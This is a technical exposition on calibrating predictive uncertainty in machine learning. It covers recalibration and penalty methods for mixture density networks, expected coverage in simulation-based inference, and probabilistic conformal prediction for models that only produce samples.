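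Dheur's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2025), repeats both statements. An appendix plots the simulated errors and describes the networks' errors as larger than all 10,000 simulated ones "in a lot of cases", but gives no count. Eleven may be the number of datasets for which the test did not reject calibration. This is a guess, though it would fit the rest of the text. The safest conclusion is that MDNs were detectably miscalibrated on many of the datasets, probably most.

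Intervals may be unreliable even on datasets where the test did not reject calibration. With 21 test rows, a network whose 90% intervals cover 81% of outcomes would have an underlying error of 0.035, which is hard to detect when even a perfect model shows an error of 0.07 by chance. A rejection on a large dataset may matter little in practice. With 5,000 test rows, an error of 0.008 would exceed nearly every simulated value, yet it can correspond to 90% intervals that cover 88% of outcomes.

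Some of the high errors also have little to do with the width of the intervals. In 13 of the 57 datasets, more than half of the outcomes are among the ten most frequent values, so the outcome is close to discrete. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an MDN puts a very narrow component with the correct probability on each value. Every PIT value is then close to 0.25 or 0.75, and the calibration error is 0.125, which is higher than the error of a model whose widths are half what they should be. Dheur and Ben Taieb left these 13 datasets out of the main analysis in their next paper because the datasets may not suit regression.

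Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2022) also found large fluctuations in performance between datasets in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, an independent comparison of Bayesian, ensemble, direct and conformal methods. They attribute these fluctuations to violations of the assumptions behind some of the methods.

### Quantile recalibration

Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses calibration data to correct the whole predicted distribution instead of one interval. It takes the PIT values $u_1,\dots,u_m$ of the calibration set and builds a function $G$, where $G(\tau)$ is the share of them at or below $\tau$. The corrected cumulative distribution at any input is

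$$F'(y\mid x)=G\big(F(y\mid x)\big).$$

If 30% of the calibration outcomes fall below the model's 10% quantile, that quantile becomes the corrected 30% quantile at every input.

With a small change, this correction is a special case of split conformal prediction. Dheur and Ben Taieb divide the count by $m+1$ instead of $m$ and use the PIT value as the score. Low outcomes have low scores, so the conformal set at level $\tau$ is everything below an upper endpoint. That endpoint is the model's quantile at the level of the $k$-th smallest calibration PIT value, with $k=\lceil(m+1)\tau\rceil$. For every $\tau$, it is also the $\tau$-quantile of the corrected distribution. By the rank argument for conformal prediction, a new outcome falls below this endpoint with probability $k/(m+1)$, which is at least $\tau$.

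The guarantee applies to each endpoint separately, so an interval can fall noticeably short of its nominal coverage when $m$ is small. If the ten PIT values in the example above are the calibration set, the corrected 90% quantile is the model's 99% quantile ($k=10$) and the corrected 10% quantile is its 4% quantile ($k=2$). New outcomes fall below these endpoints with probability at least 90% and 10%, respectively, as guaranteed. But the interval between them covers only $(10-2)/11=73\%$ of new outcomes on average, not 80%. Using the smallest PIT value for the lower endpoint instead raises this to 82%. Without this change, the shortfall is always less than $1/(m+1)$, so it is negligible with 1,000 calibration points.

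Recalibration can also change the shape of a distribution. The bell curve fitted to two narrow bumps has PIT values near 0.16 and 0.84. Recalibration multiplies the original density by the density of the PIT values, which moves nearly all of the probability to the two bumps, so a highest-density set can leave out the gap. This works only if the shape is wrong in the same way at every input. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* (2026) includes a synthetic dataset whose outcomes come from two bell curves. On that dataset, quantile recalibration reduced the CRPS of a network with a single bell curve by 9.5% and made no difference to an MDN, which could already represent both peaks.

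The form of $G$ has a large effect on the likelihood. A step function turns the predicted distribution into a set of separate points, which has no density. Joining the steps with straight lines gives a density, but a rough one, because it depends on the gaps between neighbouring PIT values. If the model was already perfectly calibrated, this interpolation raises the negative log-likelihood by about 0.42 per outcome. A larger calibration set doesn't reduce the increase, because it makes the gaps smaller but leaves their relative sizes just as uneven.

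Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore propose a smooth version that replaces each step with a steep S-shaped curve. This version loses the exact guarantee, which holds only for the step function with $m+1$, but its coverage remains approximately right.

### Penalties during training

The alternative is to train the network to be calibrated, by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss}+\lambda\times\text{penalty}.$$

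Dheur and Ben Taieb tested several penalties. Quantile regularisation, from Utpala and Rai, estimates how far the PIT values are from uniform by sorting them and summing the logarithms of the gaps between them. The penalty Dheur and Ben Taieb propose is the calibration error, which depends on counts of PIT values. Because these counts change in jumps and have no useful gradient, Dheur and Ben Taieb smooth them with the same S-shaped curves as in recalibration.

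A larger $\lambda$ tended to improve calibration and worsen everything else. Six values from 0 to 5 were tried for each dataset, and the one kept had the lowest calibration error on the validation data among those that raised the CRPS by at most 10%.

A penalty needs no separate calibration set, but it does not guarantee coverage, because it uses the PIT values of training points. Those values can be uniform even when the intervals are too narrow for new outcomes.

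### Calibration, sharpness and likelihood compared

Outcomes in different datasets have different units, so Dheur and Ben Taieb compare the methods by rank. The table lists the MDNs trained on the negative log-likelihood in order of average rank over the datasets, where 1 is best. Dheur and Ben Taieb rank 16 combinations of network and method on calibration error and CRPS, but only 10 on likelihood, because the quantile network and the step-function version have no usable density.

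| Version of the MDN | Calibration error (of 16) | CRPS (of 16) | Negative log-likelihood (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Quantile regularisation | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Penalty on the calibration error | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Recalibration, smooth | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Recalibration, straight lines | 1 | 11 | 9 |

Neighbouring ranks often don't differ significantly. But the seven best-calibrated combinations all used held-out data, and their advantage over the penalties was significant for all three networks. The penalties improved the calibration of the MDN trained on likelihood without making its CRPS, likelihood or sharpness worse. Combining a penalty with recalibration didn't significantly improve calibration further and raised the CRPS and the negative log-likelihood.

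The comparison is fair to the uncorrected MDN on accuracy because networks that needed no calibration set also trained on those rows, which gave them 80% of the data instead of 65%. Part of the apparent loss in likelihood from recalibration is therefore due to training on less data.

Dheur and Ben Taieb also report Cohen's d, the difference between two methods' average results divided by their standard deviation across the five splits. A value of −0.8 counts as a large improvement and −2 as a huge one. Cohen's d measures the size of an improvement relative to the variation across splits, not how many more outcomes the intervals contain. For example, if the calibration error falls from 0.012 to 0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.002, d is −3, even though the 90% intervals may already have covered 87% or 88% of outcomes.

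The uncorrected quantile network had the worst calibration error of all 16 methods, including both MDNs, so modelling a density instead of separate quantiles improved calibration even before any correction. MDNs with one component were significantly worse than those with three on the CRPS, likelihood and sharpness, but using more than three made little difference.

### Recalibrating at every training step

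Ordinary recalibration happens after training, so the network can't take the correction into account. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, include it in the loss. At each step, they compute the PIT values of the current batch of 512 training points, estimate their density $g$ and minimise the negative log-likelihood of the corrected distribution:

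$$-\ln p(y\mid x)-\ln g\big(F(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is lowest when the PIT values bunch together, so by itself it makes the uncorrected density less calibrated, the opposite effect to quantile regularisation. The method still works because the whole loss is the negative log-likelihood of the corrected distribution, which is the one that matters. The correction can therefore supply some of the distribution's shape.

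The correction learned during training has no coverage guarantee, because the batch consists of training points. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore recalibrate once more on held-out data after training. The correction during training nearly doubles the time per batch.

On the 44 datasets left after removing the near-discrete ones, the new method had a better likelihood than both ordinary recalibration and an uncorrected MDN trained on more data. Its calibration error was about the same as that of ordinary recalibration, and CRPS did not differ significantly between the methods. The correction helps less when the mixture can already fit the true shape. The gain in likelihood was largest for a network that predicts a single Gaussian, and with ten components the improvement over the uncorrected MDN was no longer significant.

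Surprisingly, all the recalibrated distributions were sharper than the uncorrected ones, with smaller standard deviations. Dheur and Ben Taieb conclude that the uncorrected MDN was underconfident. Bai and colleagues found the opposite, a shortfall in coverage, in large networks trained for a fixed 1,500 passes. Early stopping and the extra training data could plausibly explain the difference.

However, a large standard deviation does not prove that the 90% intervals are too wide. The heavy-tailed mixture from the previous section has weight 0.99 on a component of width 1 and weight 0.01 on one of width 10. Its standard deviation is 41% larger than that of the first component alone, but its 90% interval is only about 2% longer. The uncorrected networks may likewise have had tails that were too heavy but 90% intervals of about the right width.

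### Errors that cancel

All of these results use PIT values pooled across all test cases, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* gives the example of a self-driving car that is overconfident in fog and underconfident in clear weather.

Suppose a car predicts the position of another vehicle, and half of the cases are in fog. Its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 metres in fog and 1 metre in clear weather, but the model predicts standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.25 metres. Its 90% intervals cover 81% of outcomes in fog, 96% in clear weather and 89% overall. The calibration error is 0.003, which is less than a perfect model typically has on 5,000 test cases, so quantile recalibration would hardly change the intervals.

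Grouping the cases by predicted distribution reveals the problem. Where the model predicts a standard deviation of 1.6 metres, the actual standard deviation is 2 metres. Auto-calibration rules this out. A model is auto-calibrated if, among all cases with the same predicted distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This condition implies uniform PIT values and is stricter.

Auto-calibration is still a weaker condition than correct coverage at every input. The climatological forecaster, which issues the same distribution every day, is auto-calibrated. Suppose the true standard deviations were 1.25 metres in fog and 0.8 metres in clear weather, and the model always predicted 1 metre. The coverage would again be 81% and 96%, but this time the model would make the same prediction in both conditions, and the outcomes for fog and clear weather combined would nearly follow it. A test of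 auto-calibration can therefore detect only differences that the model's predictions reflect.

The paper proves that a model's expected score, whether the negative log-likelihood or the CRPS, is the sum of three parts:

- calibration error, here meaning the gap between each predicted distribution and what happens when the model predicts it
- lack of sharpness, which is the information in the inputs that the predictions fail to use
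- the randomness of the outcome itself, which no model can remove

In both versions of the fog example, the negative log-likelihood is about 0.05 per case higher than it could be. This excess is all calibration error in the first version and nearly all lack of sharpness in the second. The score alone can't distinguish the two. For real data, it also can't show whether improvement is possible, because the size of the third part is unknown.

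The paper tests auto-calibration by pairing each prediction with its observed outcome, then with an outcome drawn from the prediction. If the model is auto-calibrated, the two sets of pairs have the same distribution. The experiments used nine UCI datasets, a bike-sharing dataset and the synthetic one, with 20 random splits each. At the 5% level, the test rejected auto-calibration for MDNs and other models on most datasets, except those with very few test cases. Quantile recalibration did not fix this, though it did best on a separate test of whether the PIT values were uniform.

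The paper's own method replaces each prediction with a weighted set of calibration outcomes, giving more weight to those for which the model had made a similar prediction. It passed the auto-calibration test much more often and did about as well as the uncorrected models on the PIT test.

The table shows the CRPS for MDNs, relative to an MDN trained without the calibration data. Lower is better.

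| Dataset | Test cases | Calibration data used for training instead | Paper's method | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 31 | 0.960 | 1.326 | 1.058 |
| Housing | 51 | 0.944 | 1.175 | 1.007 |
| Energy | 77 | 0.794 | 0.594 | 1.019 |
| Concrete | 103 | 0.934 | 1.032 | 1.003 |
| Wine | 160 | 1.005 | 1.015 | 1.020 |
| Kin8nm | 819 | 0.962 | 1.001 | 0.997 |
| Power | 957 | 0.986 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
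| Naval | 1,193 | 1.002 | 0.455 | 0.907 |
| Bike | 1,738 | 0.947 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
| Synthetic | 2,000 | 0.999 | 1.006 | 1.000 |
| Protein | 4,573 | 0.957 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

On seven of the eleven datasets, using the extra data for training improved the score more than any recalibration method in the comparison did. The paper's method had large gains on two datasets and did much worse on the two smallest, where it had few calibration outcomes to choose from. Results on the small datasets vary a lot between splits; for yacht, the standard deviation of the first column is 0.365.

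### When the uncorrected density is good enough

These studies offer a good deal of support for using an MDN's intervals without correction. In 2023, the uncorrected MDN ranked best on likelihood and among the best on the CRPS. In the 2024 experiments, its distributions were, if anything, too wide. On large datasets, a p-value of zero can occur when 90% intervals cover 88%, a shortfall that many users would accept. The 2026 scores suggest that 1,000 more rows often help more in training than in calibration, at least for someone who cares about the accuracy of the whole distribution.

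This case holds for networks like the ones in these studies: MDNs with a few components, a modest number of units and early stopping, tested on rows drawn at random from the same table as the training data. It also concerns averages, and because results vary between datasets, a good average doesn't establish that calibration will be good on the next one. The calibration error combines all levels and doesn't distinguish overcoverage from undercoverage, so none of the comparisons shows how many datasets had 90% intervals with a coverage of, say, 85% or less.

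Checking coverage requires labelled data outside the training set. A set of 1,000 held-out rows is enough to check a 90% interval, and the same rows would be enough to recalibrate the model, so skipping calibration saves data only if the check is skipped too. Holding out 1,000 rows from a dataset of 50,000 leaves nearly all the data for training. A dataset of 200 rows is too small for this, and datasets of that size are where undercoverage is likely to be worst and the tests are least able to detect it.

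## Posterior estimates for scientific simulators

Some density models learn from computer-generated data, which can be extended more easily than a typical dataset of 200 rows. Many sciences use simulators, programs that take parameters, such as the masses of two black holes, and return randomly varying data, such as the signal in a gravitational-wave detector. Scientists usually have the data and want to estimate the parameters. The laser-plasma accelerator study addressed a problem of this kind, and its intervals needed almost no correction, but results for other simulators have been worse.

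### Learning parameters from simulated data

The approach is called simulation-based inference. Here the outcome to predict is the parameters, written $\theta$, and the input $x$ is the data. Researchers choose a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses what they believe about the parameters before seeing any data. They draw $\theta$ from the prior, run the simulator and record the pair $(\theta, x)$. After $n$ runs they have a training set. They want the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data:

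$$p(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}.$$

Computing $p(x\mid\theta)$ is usually impractical because it would mean summing over every random path the program could take. A conditional density model doesn't need it, because the posterior is the conditional distribution of $\theta$ given $x$ among simulated pairs. A flexible model trained on those pairs by negative log-likelihood should therefore approach the posterior as $n$ grows. This method is called neural posterior estimation, and the model is often a normalizing flow.

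Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones, which combine the parameters of one simulation with the data of another. If the two kinds are equally common and $d$ is the ideal classifier's probability that a pair is genuine, then

$$\frac{d}{1-d}=\frac{p(\theta,x)}{p(\theta)\,p(x)}=\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)},$$

so multiplying the prior by $d/(1-d)$ gives the posterior.

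Flows and classifiers of this kind need training only once and then work for any observation, while other methods start again for each one. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) runs many simulations and keeps the parameters whose simulated data came closest to the observed data. Sequential methods train a network in rounds, and each round after the first simulates mainly from parameters that are plausible under the previous round's estimate.

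### Expected coverage

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured how reliable these methods are. Let $C(x)$ be the model's highest-density set of parameters at level $1-\alpha$. Its expected coverage is

$$\mathbb E_{p(\theta,x)}\big[\mathbf 1(\theta\in C(x))\big],$$

which is marginal coverage for pairs drawn from the prior and the simulator. To estimate it, one simulates new pairs and counts how often the set computed from $x$ contains the $\theta$ that produced $x$. A method is conservative if its expected coverage is at least the nominal level and overconfident if it is lower.

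For example, if $\theta$ has a standard normal prior and the simulator adds standard normal noise to it, the posterior is normal with mean $x/2$ and variance ½. Its 90% set, $x/2\pm1.16$, has an expected coverage of exactly 90%.

Hermans and colleagues found the sets by evaluating the density on a grid, which takes too much computation when there are many parameters. One can instead estimate the density cut-off from the model's samples. Users of the sbi software package can run such a check by following its guide *How to run expected coverage*.

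### Seven simulators

The benchmarks ranged from an invented problem to two from astronomy.

| Benchmark | Parameters to infer | Simulated data | Seconds per 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLCP (invented) | 2 of 5 parameters of a bell curve in the plane | four points | 0.2 |
| Queue | 3 arrival and service parameters | times between departures | 0.2 |
| Particle collisions | Fermi's constant | scattering angles | 0.2 |
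| Epidemic on a grid | infection and recovery rates | one snapshot | 9 |
| Predators and prey | 2 predator parameters | population histories | 19 |
| Gravitational waves | masses of two black holes | detector signals | 545 |
| Stellar stream | dark matter mass | density of stars along the stream | 39,369 |

The simulation budgets ran from $2^{10}$ (1,024) to $2^{17}$ (131,072), and the nominal levels from 5% to 95%. For each budget, Hermans and colleagues trained five flows and five classifiers and tested them on at least 5,000 new pairs (100,000 for most benchmarks). For the methods that start again for each observation (two versions of ABC and three sequential methods), they repeated the whole procedure on 300 simulated observations. With 300 repetitions, the standard error of a coverage estimate near 90% is 1.7 percentage points, so a shortfall of two or three points could go undetected.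 With 100,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.1 points.

All seven methods were overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small simulation budgets, but a large budget didn't rule it out. Methods that train once were generally more conservative than those that retrain for each observation, which were often overconfident at small budgets, the setting they are designed for. The results are coverage curves for each combination of method, benchmark and budget, and don't include a typical size for the shortfall in coverage.

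Sequential methods may reinforce their own errors. If an early round wrongly gives some parameters almost no probability, later rounds rarely simulate from them and so are unlikely to correct the mistake. Hermans and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation.

ABC's overconfidence is more surprising, because it kept the closest 100 of 1,024 simulations, and such loose matching might be expected to make the sets too wide. However, accepting poor matches can also move the estimated posterior to the wrong place, and a density estimated from 100 points is rough.

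Checking coverage also takes much more computation for methods that start again for each observation. On the stellar stream, 300 repetitions at the largest budget would need about 49 years on a single processor core for the simulations alone, so Hermans and colleagues left these methods out of both astronomy benchmarks. On the benchmarks that included every method, evaluating one method took about 2,800 processor-days if it started again each time and about 200 if it trained once. The check is also less informative for a sequential method, because it measures only how the procedure performed on other observations, whereas for a flow trained once it measures the model that will analyse the real data.

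### Ensembles

Hermans and colleagues also tested ensembles, which average the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations from different random starting values. The ensembles' expected coverage was consistently higher than the average for single networks.

Averaging the posteriors predicted by several networks helps because their errors differ. Suppose the true posterior has a standard deviation of 1, and every network predicts that width correctly but misplaces the centre by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single network's 90% interval then covers 86% of true values. The average of five such predicted posteriors is wider, because their centres are spread out, and better centred, so its 90% interval covers about 92%.

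If all five networks make the same error, the average is no wider and no better centred than any one of them, and coverage stays at 86%. Networks trained on the same few simulations probably share many of their errors, which may be why some of the ensembles were still overconfident.

Training each network in an ensemble on its own resampled version of the data should make the networks disagree more, but it didn't always raise coverage. Hermans and colleagues suggest this is because each network effectively has less data to learn from. On the SLCP benchmark, larger ensembles had higher coverage with or without resampling.

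An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train but needs no extra simulations, so it is an easy first remedy. The evidence for its effect on coverage is only empirical, so users still need to measure the ensemble's coverage.

### Is it better to be too cautious?

Hermans and colleagues argue that sets should be too wide rather than too narrow at every simulation budget, because scientists often make progress by ruling out parameter values. A set that is too narrow can exclude the true value and send later research in the wrong direction. They consider a set that is too wide much less harmful, because it only fails to exclude some wrong values.

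Common measures of accuracy don't reflect this difference. Hermans and colleagues give an example with two approximate posteriors, one too narrow and one too wide. A classifier trained to tell samples of each from samples of the true posterior scored 0.7 in both cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

How much worse an overly narrow interval is than an overly wide one depends on the use. An overly wide interval can also lead to an unnecessary follow-up experiment, or hide a real effect because it still includes zero.

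Hermans and colleagues also point out a weakness in their own criterion: an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior has exactly the nominal expected coverage at every level, like the climatological forecaster. The example with standard normal noise illustrates this numerically. The last column is the average of $\ln \hat p(\theta\mid x)-\ln p(\theta)$, where $\hat p$ is the estimate, and measures how much the estimate improves on the prior by using the data.

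| Estimate | Length of 90% interval | Expected coverage | Coverage when $x=3$ | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.33 | 90% | 90% | 0.35 |
| Width 20% too small | 1.86 | 81% | 81% | 0.29 |
| Width 25% too large | 2.91 | 96% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Prior | 3.29 | 90% | 58% | 0 |

The third row supports the preference for caution, because the wide estimate loses slightly less information than the narrow one and never excludes the true value more often than it should.

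The prior also counts as conservative, but for unusual data such as $x=3$ its interval misses the true value 42% of the time. A method can therefore be conservative on average and still exclude the true value when the data are unusual, which is the error that caution is meant to prevent.

The criterion therefore needs to be used with a second measure, such as information gain, as Hermans and colleagues recommend. In *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023) state the goal as the highest expected log density among estimates with the right coverage. This is close to the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

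*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy's 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Liège, has an example in which calibration and average log density favor different posterior estimates. The task is to infer two parameters, one of them the strength of gravity, from the simulated fall of a feather. A calibration test on 1,000 simulated pairs rejected the flow's posterior (p = 0.00003) but not the classifier's (p = 0.22). Yet the flow gave the true parameters a higher average log density, 1.55 against 0.90, so its posterior was closer to the true one on average.

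The issue remains current in cosmology, where, according to Alokda (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, researchers typically validate simulation-based inference with coverage-based tests.

Whether an estimate is conservative can also depend on the scale of the parameters, because highest-density sets do. In Delaunoy's example, the 95% set for $\theta$ runs from −1.95 to 1.95, which corresponds to 0.14 to 7.02 for $e^\theta$, but the 95% set computed directly for $e^\theta$ runs from 0.03 to 5.23. A change of scale can make an imperfect conservative estimate overconfident. Delaunoy's claim that this can happen to any conservative estimate is too strong, because the exact posterior and the prior have nominal coverage on every scale.

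### Training networks to be cautious

Several methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. Delaunoy's thesis develops one called balancing. For the ideal classifier in ratio estimation, the average output on genuine pairs and the average output on mismatched pairs add up to one. Balancing penalizes any departure from that sum. It takes little computation, and Delaunoy and coauthors later extended it to flows. The balanced models often produced posteriors that were close to calibrated or too wide, but the method can fail to prevent overconfidence when there are very few simulations.

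Falkiewicz and colleagues penalise the coverage error directly. For each training pair, they estimate the quantity $H$ from HPD-split. If the model is calibrated, $H$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so they sort the values in each batch and penalise departures from even spacing. A one-sided version penalises only departures toward overconfidence. They keep the usual training loss because a model that returned the prior for every observation would also make the penalty zero.

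Falkiewicz and colleagues tested the one-sided version on six of the seven benchmarks. The penalised classifiers were conservative nearly everywhere, except on SLCP with 1,024 simulations. Their log densities were close to those of unpenalised classifiers and typically better than those of balanced classifiers. The penalised flows remained overconfident on gravitational waves at every budget. Falkiewicz and colleagues attribute both failures to a penalty that was too weak. This is plausible, but it means the right strength varies between problems and has to be found by measuring coverage. A stronger penalty also lowers the log density.

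The penalty roughly doubled training time on a graphics processor. Like the calibration penalties for ordinary regression, it doesn't guarantee coverage on new pairs. *Generalizing Coverage Plots for Simulation-Based Inference* proposes another training objective, based on the total variation distance between distributions, that encourages coverage.

A different remedy is for simulators so slow that only tens or hundreds of runs are possible. With so little data, many networks fit equally well but disagree about new observations, and a Bayesian neural network averages over them. *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) uses a prior over the network's parameters that makes the untrained network's average prediction close to $p(\theta)$. The network therefore starts near the last row of the table, with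 correct expected coverage but no information from the observation, and moves toward the posterior as simulations are added. Ordinary Gaussian priors on the network's parameters had poor coverage before training.

Their paper reports conservative posteriors with as few as about ten simulations, but the thesis covering the same work reports slightly overconfident results in places and notes that conservativeness "is not strictly guaranteed". It adds that the method may need orders of magnitude more simulations to match the log density of an ordinary flow. Giving the prior a hundredth of its normal weight speeds up learning but sometimes brings overconfidence back.

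The method's practical test was a cosmology problem with two unknowns, the density of matter in the universe and how unevenly it is spread. The full set of 44,100 simulations took over 35 million processor-hours, about 800 each. Delaunoy and colleagues trained on up to 1,800 simulations and tested on 200. A single network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative, but it predicted reasonably well only when its prior was given less weight. With 200 test simulations, an estimated coverage near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small shortfall could have gone unnoticed.

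### Calibrating with fresh simulations

Users of a simulator can generate as many calibration pairs as their computing time allows, without collecting or labeling data. These pairs come from the same prior and program as the training pairs, so they are exchangeable with any new simulated pair. Generating 1,000 pairs takes less than 20 seconds on one core for the five fastest benchmarks and 11 hours for the stellar stream. It would take about 800,000 hours for the cosmology simulations.

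The simplest correction is to report the model's set at whichever level gives the desired expected coverage on fresh pairs. Conformal calibration does this with a finite-sample guarantee. Delaunoy's thesis describes a conformal method that uses the reciprocal of the model's density as the score. This gives the same sets as using the negative density. Both scores apply the same density cut-off to every observation, so the sets tend to undercover where the posterior is wide.

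*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods that adapt the cut-off to the observation. One fits a regression tree that groups observations with similar scores, then calibrates within each group. The other replaces each score with its rank among the scores of 1,000 draws from the model at the same observation. If the score is the negative density, this second method is HPD-split with the integral estimated from samples. Both guarantee marginal coverage, and the tree method also guarantees coverage within each group.

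Cabezas and colleagues used ten benchmarks with known posteriors, a 90% level and 10,000 simulations per benchmark, 2,000 of them for calibration. The uncorrected flow's sets were too small on one two-parameter benchmark, a mixture of bell curves, and too large on another, which has crescent-shaped posteriors, so such flows are not always overconfident. To measure coverage at single observations, they drew parameters from the true posterior and counted how many fell in the set. By this measure, the two adaptive methods were better than the alternatives on eight of the ten benchmarks. On the predator-prey benchmark, a single cut-off did better.

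This evidence has two weaknesses. For most of the benchmarks, true posterior samples were available at only ten observations, so the measure gives little information about coverage elsewhere. And the tree's guarantee requires separate data for forming the groups and for setting the cut-offs, but the experiments used all the calibration pairs for both. Cabezas and colleagues say this had minimal effect on marginal coverage. The tree also needed at least 300 pairs per group, so with 2,000 pairs it could form at most six groups. With a total budget of 2,000 simulations, the tree did no better than a single cut-off, while the rank method was among the best on nine of ten benchmarks.

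### What fresh simulations cannot check

The guarantee holds on average over the prior, which the researchers chose. In the example with standard normal noise, the exact posterior's 90% intervals contain the true value 98% of the time when $\theta=0$, but only 63% of the time when $\theta=2$. Particle physicists often want 90% coverage whatever the true value is, which requires other methods. Some of these train a network to estimate a separate cut-off for each $\theta$.

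All these corrections also assume the simulator is right. Hermans and colleagues state this assumption and treat the gap between simulation and reality as a separate problem. If the simulator omits a source of noise, the training, calibration and test pairs all lack it, so expected coverage can be exactly 90% in simulation and much lower for real measurements.

Real data may also be unlike anything in the training set. Delaunoy's thesis cites work in which tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the data drastically changed the estimated posterior. One check is to simulate new data using parameters drawn from the estimated posterior and compare them with the real observation. A large difference suggests that the simulator or the estimate is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that the intervals have the right coverage. Another approach is to correct the posterior using real observations whose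 parameters are known from more costly measurements.

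## Models that only produce samples

Many outcome models can draw plausible results but give no usable formula for the probability of a particular one. Diffusion models usually work this way. The scores described so far need the model's cumulative distribution or density, so they don't apply directly.

If the outcome is a single number, the samples give a rough interval. Suppose the model is exact and draws $K$ samples at some input. The real outcome is then one more draw from the same distribution, so its rank among the samples is equally likely to be any of $K+1$ values. The interval from the smallest to the largest of ten samples therefore covers 9/11, or 82%, of outcomes. With 30 samples, the interval from the second smallest to the second largest covers 27/31, or 87%. Even an exact model can thus undercover because it drew too few samples.

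Outcomes made of several numbers, such as locations, can't be ranked from smallest to largest, so they have no quantiles. One can compute an interval for each number separately, but ten independent numbers all fall inside their 90% intervals only 35% of the time. With 99% intervals, all ten fall inside at least 90% of the time, even if the numbers are dependent. Together the intervals form a box, which fits badly if the outcomes lie along a diagonal or in separate clusters.

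### A ball around every sample

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, proposed a method that needs only samples and works in any number of dimensions. Probabilistic conformal prediction (PCP) has five steps:

1. Train a conditional generative model on the training set and freeze it.
2. Draw $K$ samples from the model at each of the $m$ calibration inputs.
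3. Score each calibration outcome by its distance to the nearest of its own $K$ samples.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest score as the radius $r$, with $k=\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as before.
5. At a new input, draw $K$ samples $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_K$ and report every outcome within $r$ of at least one of them:

$$C(x)=\bigcup_{j=1}^{K}\{y:\ \lVert y-\hat y_j\rVert\le r\}.$$

For example, with 19 calibration cases, three samples per input and a nominal level of 90%, $k=18$. At one calibration input, the model draws 1.0, 4.0 and 4.5, and the outcome is 3.4. The distances are 2.4, 0.6 and 1.1, so the score is the smallest, 0.6. If the 18th smallest of the 19 scores is 0.8 and the model draws 2.0, 2.6 and 7.0 at a new input, the balls of radius 0.8 are the intervals 1.2 to 2.8, 1.8 to 3.4 and 6.2 to 7.8. The first two overlap, so the reported set is 1.2 to 3.4 and 6.2 to 7.8, with a total length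 of 3.8. The set leaves out 5, which is 2.0 from the nearest sample. The sample at 7.0 adds 1.6 to the length whether it belongs to a real second cluster or is a rare draw from the tail.

The rank argument for split conformal prediction still works because each case has its own independent samples, so the cases stay exchangeable with their samples attached. Wang and colleagues prove that marginal coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$, where the probability is over both the data and the model's random draws. Two runs at the same input therefore give different sets. The guarantee no longer applies if someone redraws the samples until the set looks small.

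In their experiments, they used the 90% quantile of the $m$ scores without the "+1". They show that this can lower the guaranteed coverage by up to $1/(m+1)$, which is negligible for 2,000 calibration points and about one percentage point for 100.

### What more samples can and cannot do

Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples per input, $K$, from 10 to 100 and found that the average set size fell quickly at first and then slowly as $K$ grew. They chose 40 samples for single outcomes and 1,000 for pairs.

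One can calculate where the size levels off if the model is exact. Suppose that the outcome is standard normal, so the shortest 90% interval has length 3.29. With one sample, the difference between the outcome and the sample has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the radius is 2.33 and the set has length 4.65. With many samples, the number of them within $r$ of a point $y$ is approximately Poisson with mean $2Kr\,p(y)$, so PCP misses an outcome at $y$ with probability

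$$e^{-2Kr\,p(y)}.$$

This probability must average 10% over outcomes, which gives $2Kr\approx 11.6$ and a total length of about 3.9, 19% longer than the shortest interval. Drawing more samples doesn't shorten the set, because $r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ and $2Kr$ stays the same. The set has small holes near the centre, where it leaves out about 1% of the outcomes, and it includes nearly half of the region around two standard deviations from the centre, which the shortest interval leaves out.

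The same formula gives the number of separate pieces. A sample is the right-hand end of a piece if no other sample lies within $2r$ above it, which also has probability $e^{-2Kr\,p(y)}$. In a 90% set, about one sample in ten is therefore the right-hand end of a piece, so 1,000 samples of a single number give about 100 pieces.

In $q$ dimensions, the radius shrinks only as $K^{-1/q}$, where $K$ is the number of samples. Halving the radius takes twice as many samples when the output is a single number and 1,024 times as many when it has ten dimensions.

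Wang and colleagues also propose a variant, HD-PCP, which draws extra samples and discards those with the lowest density. This removes many of the isolated pieces and keeps the guarantee, but it requires a density, so it can't be used with a model that only produces samples.

### Where a taxi passenger gets out

Their main example predicts the latitude and longitude of a New York taxi passenger's drop-off from the pickup place and time. In each of ten random splits, they used 7,800 trips for training, 2,000 for calibration and 200 for testing. The model was an MDN, so they could compare PCP with methods that need a density.

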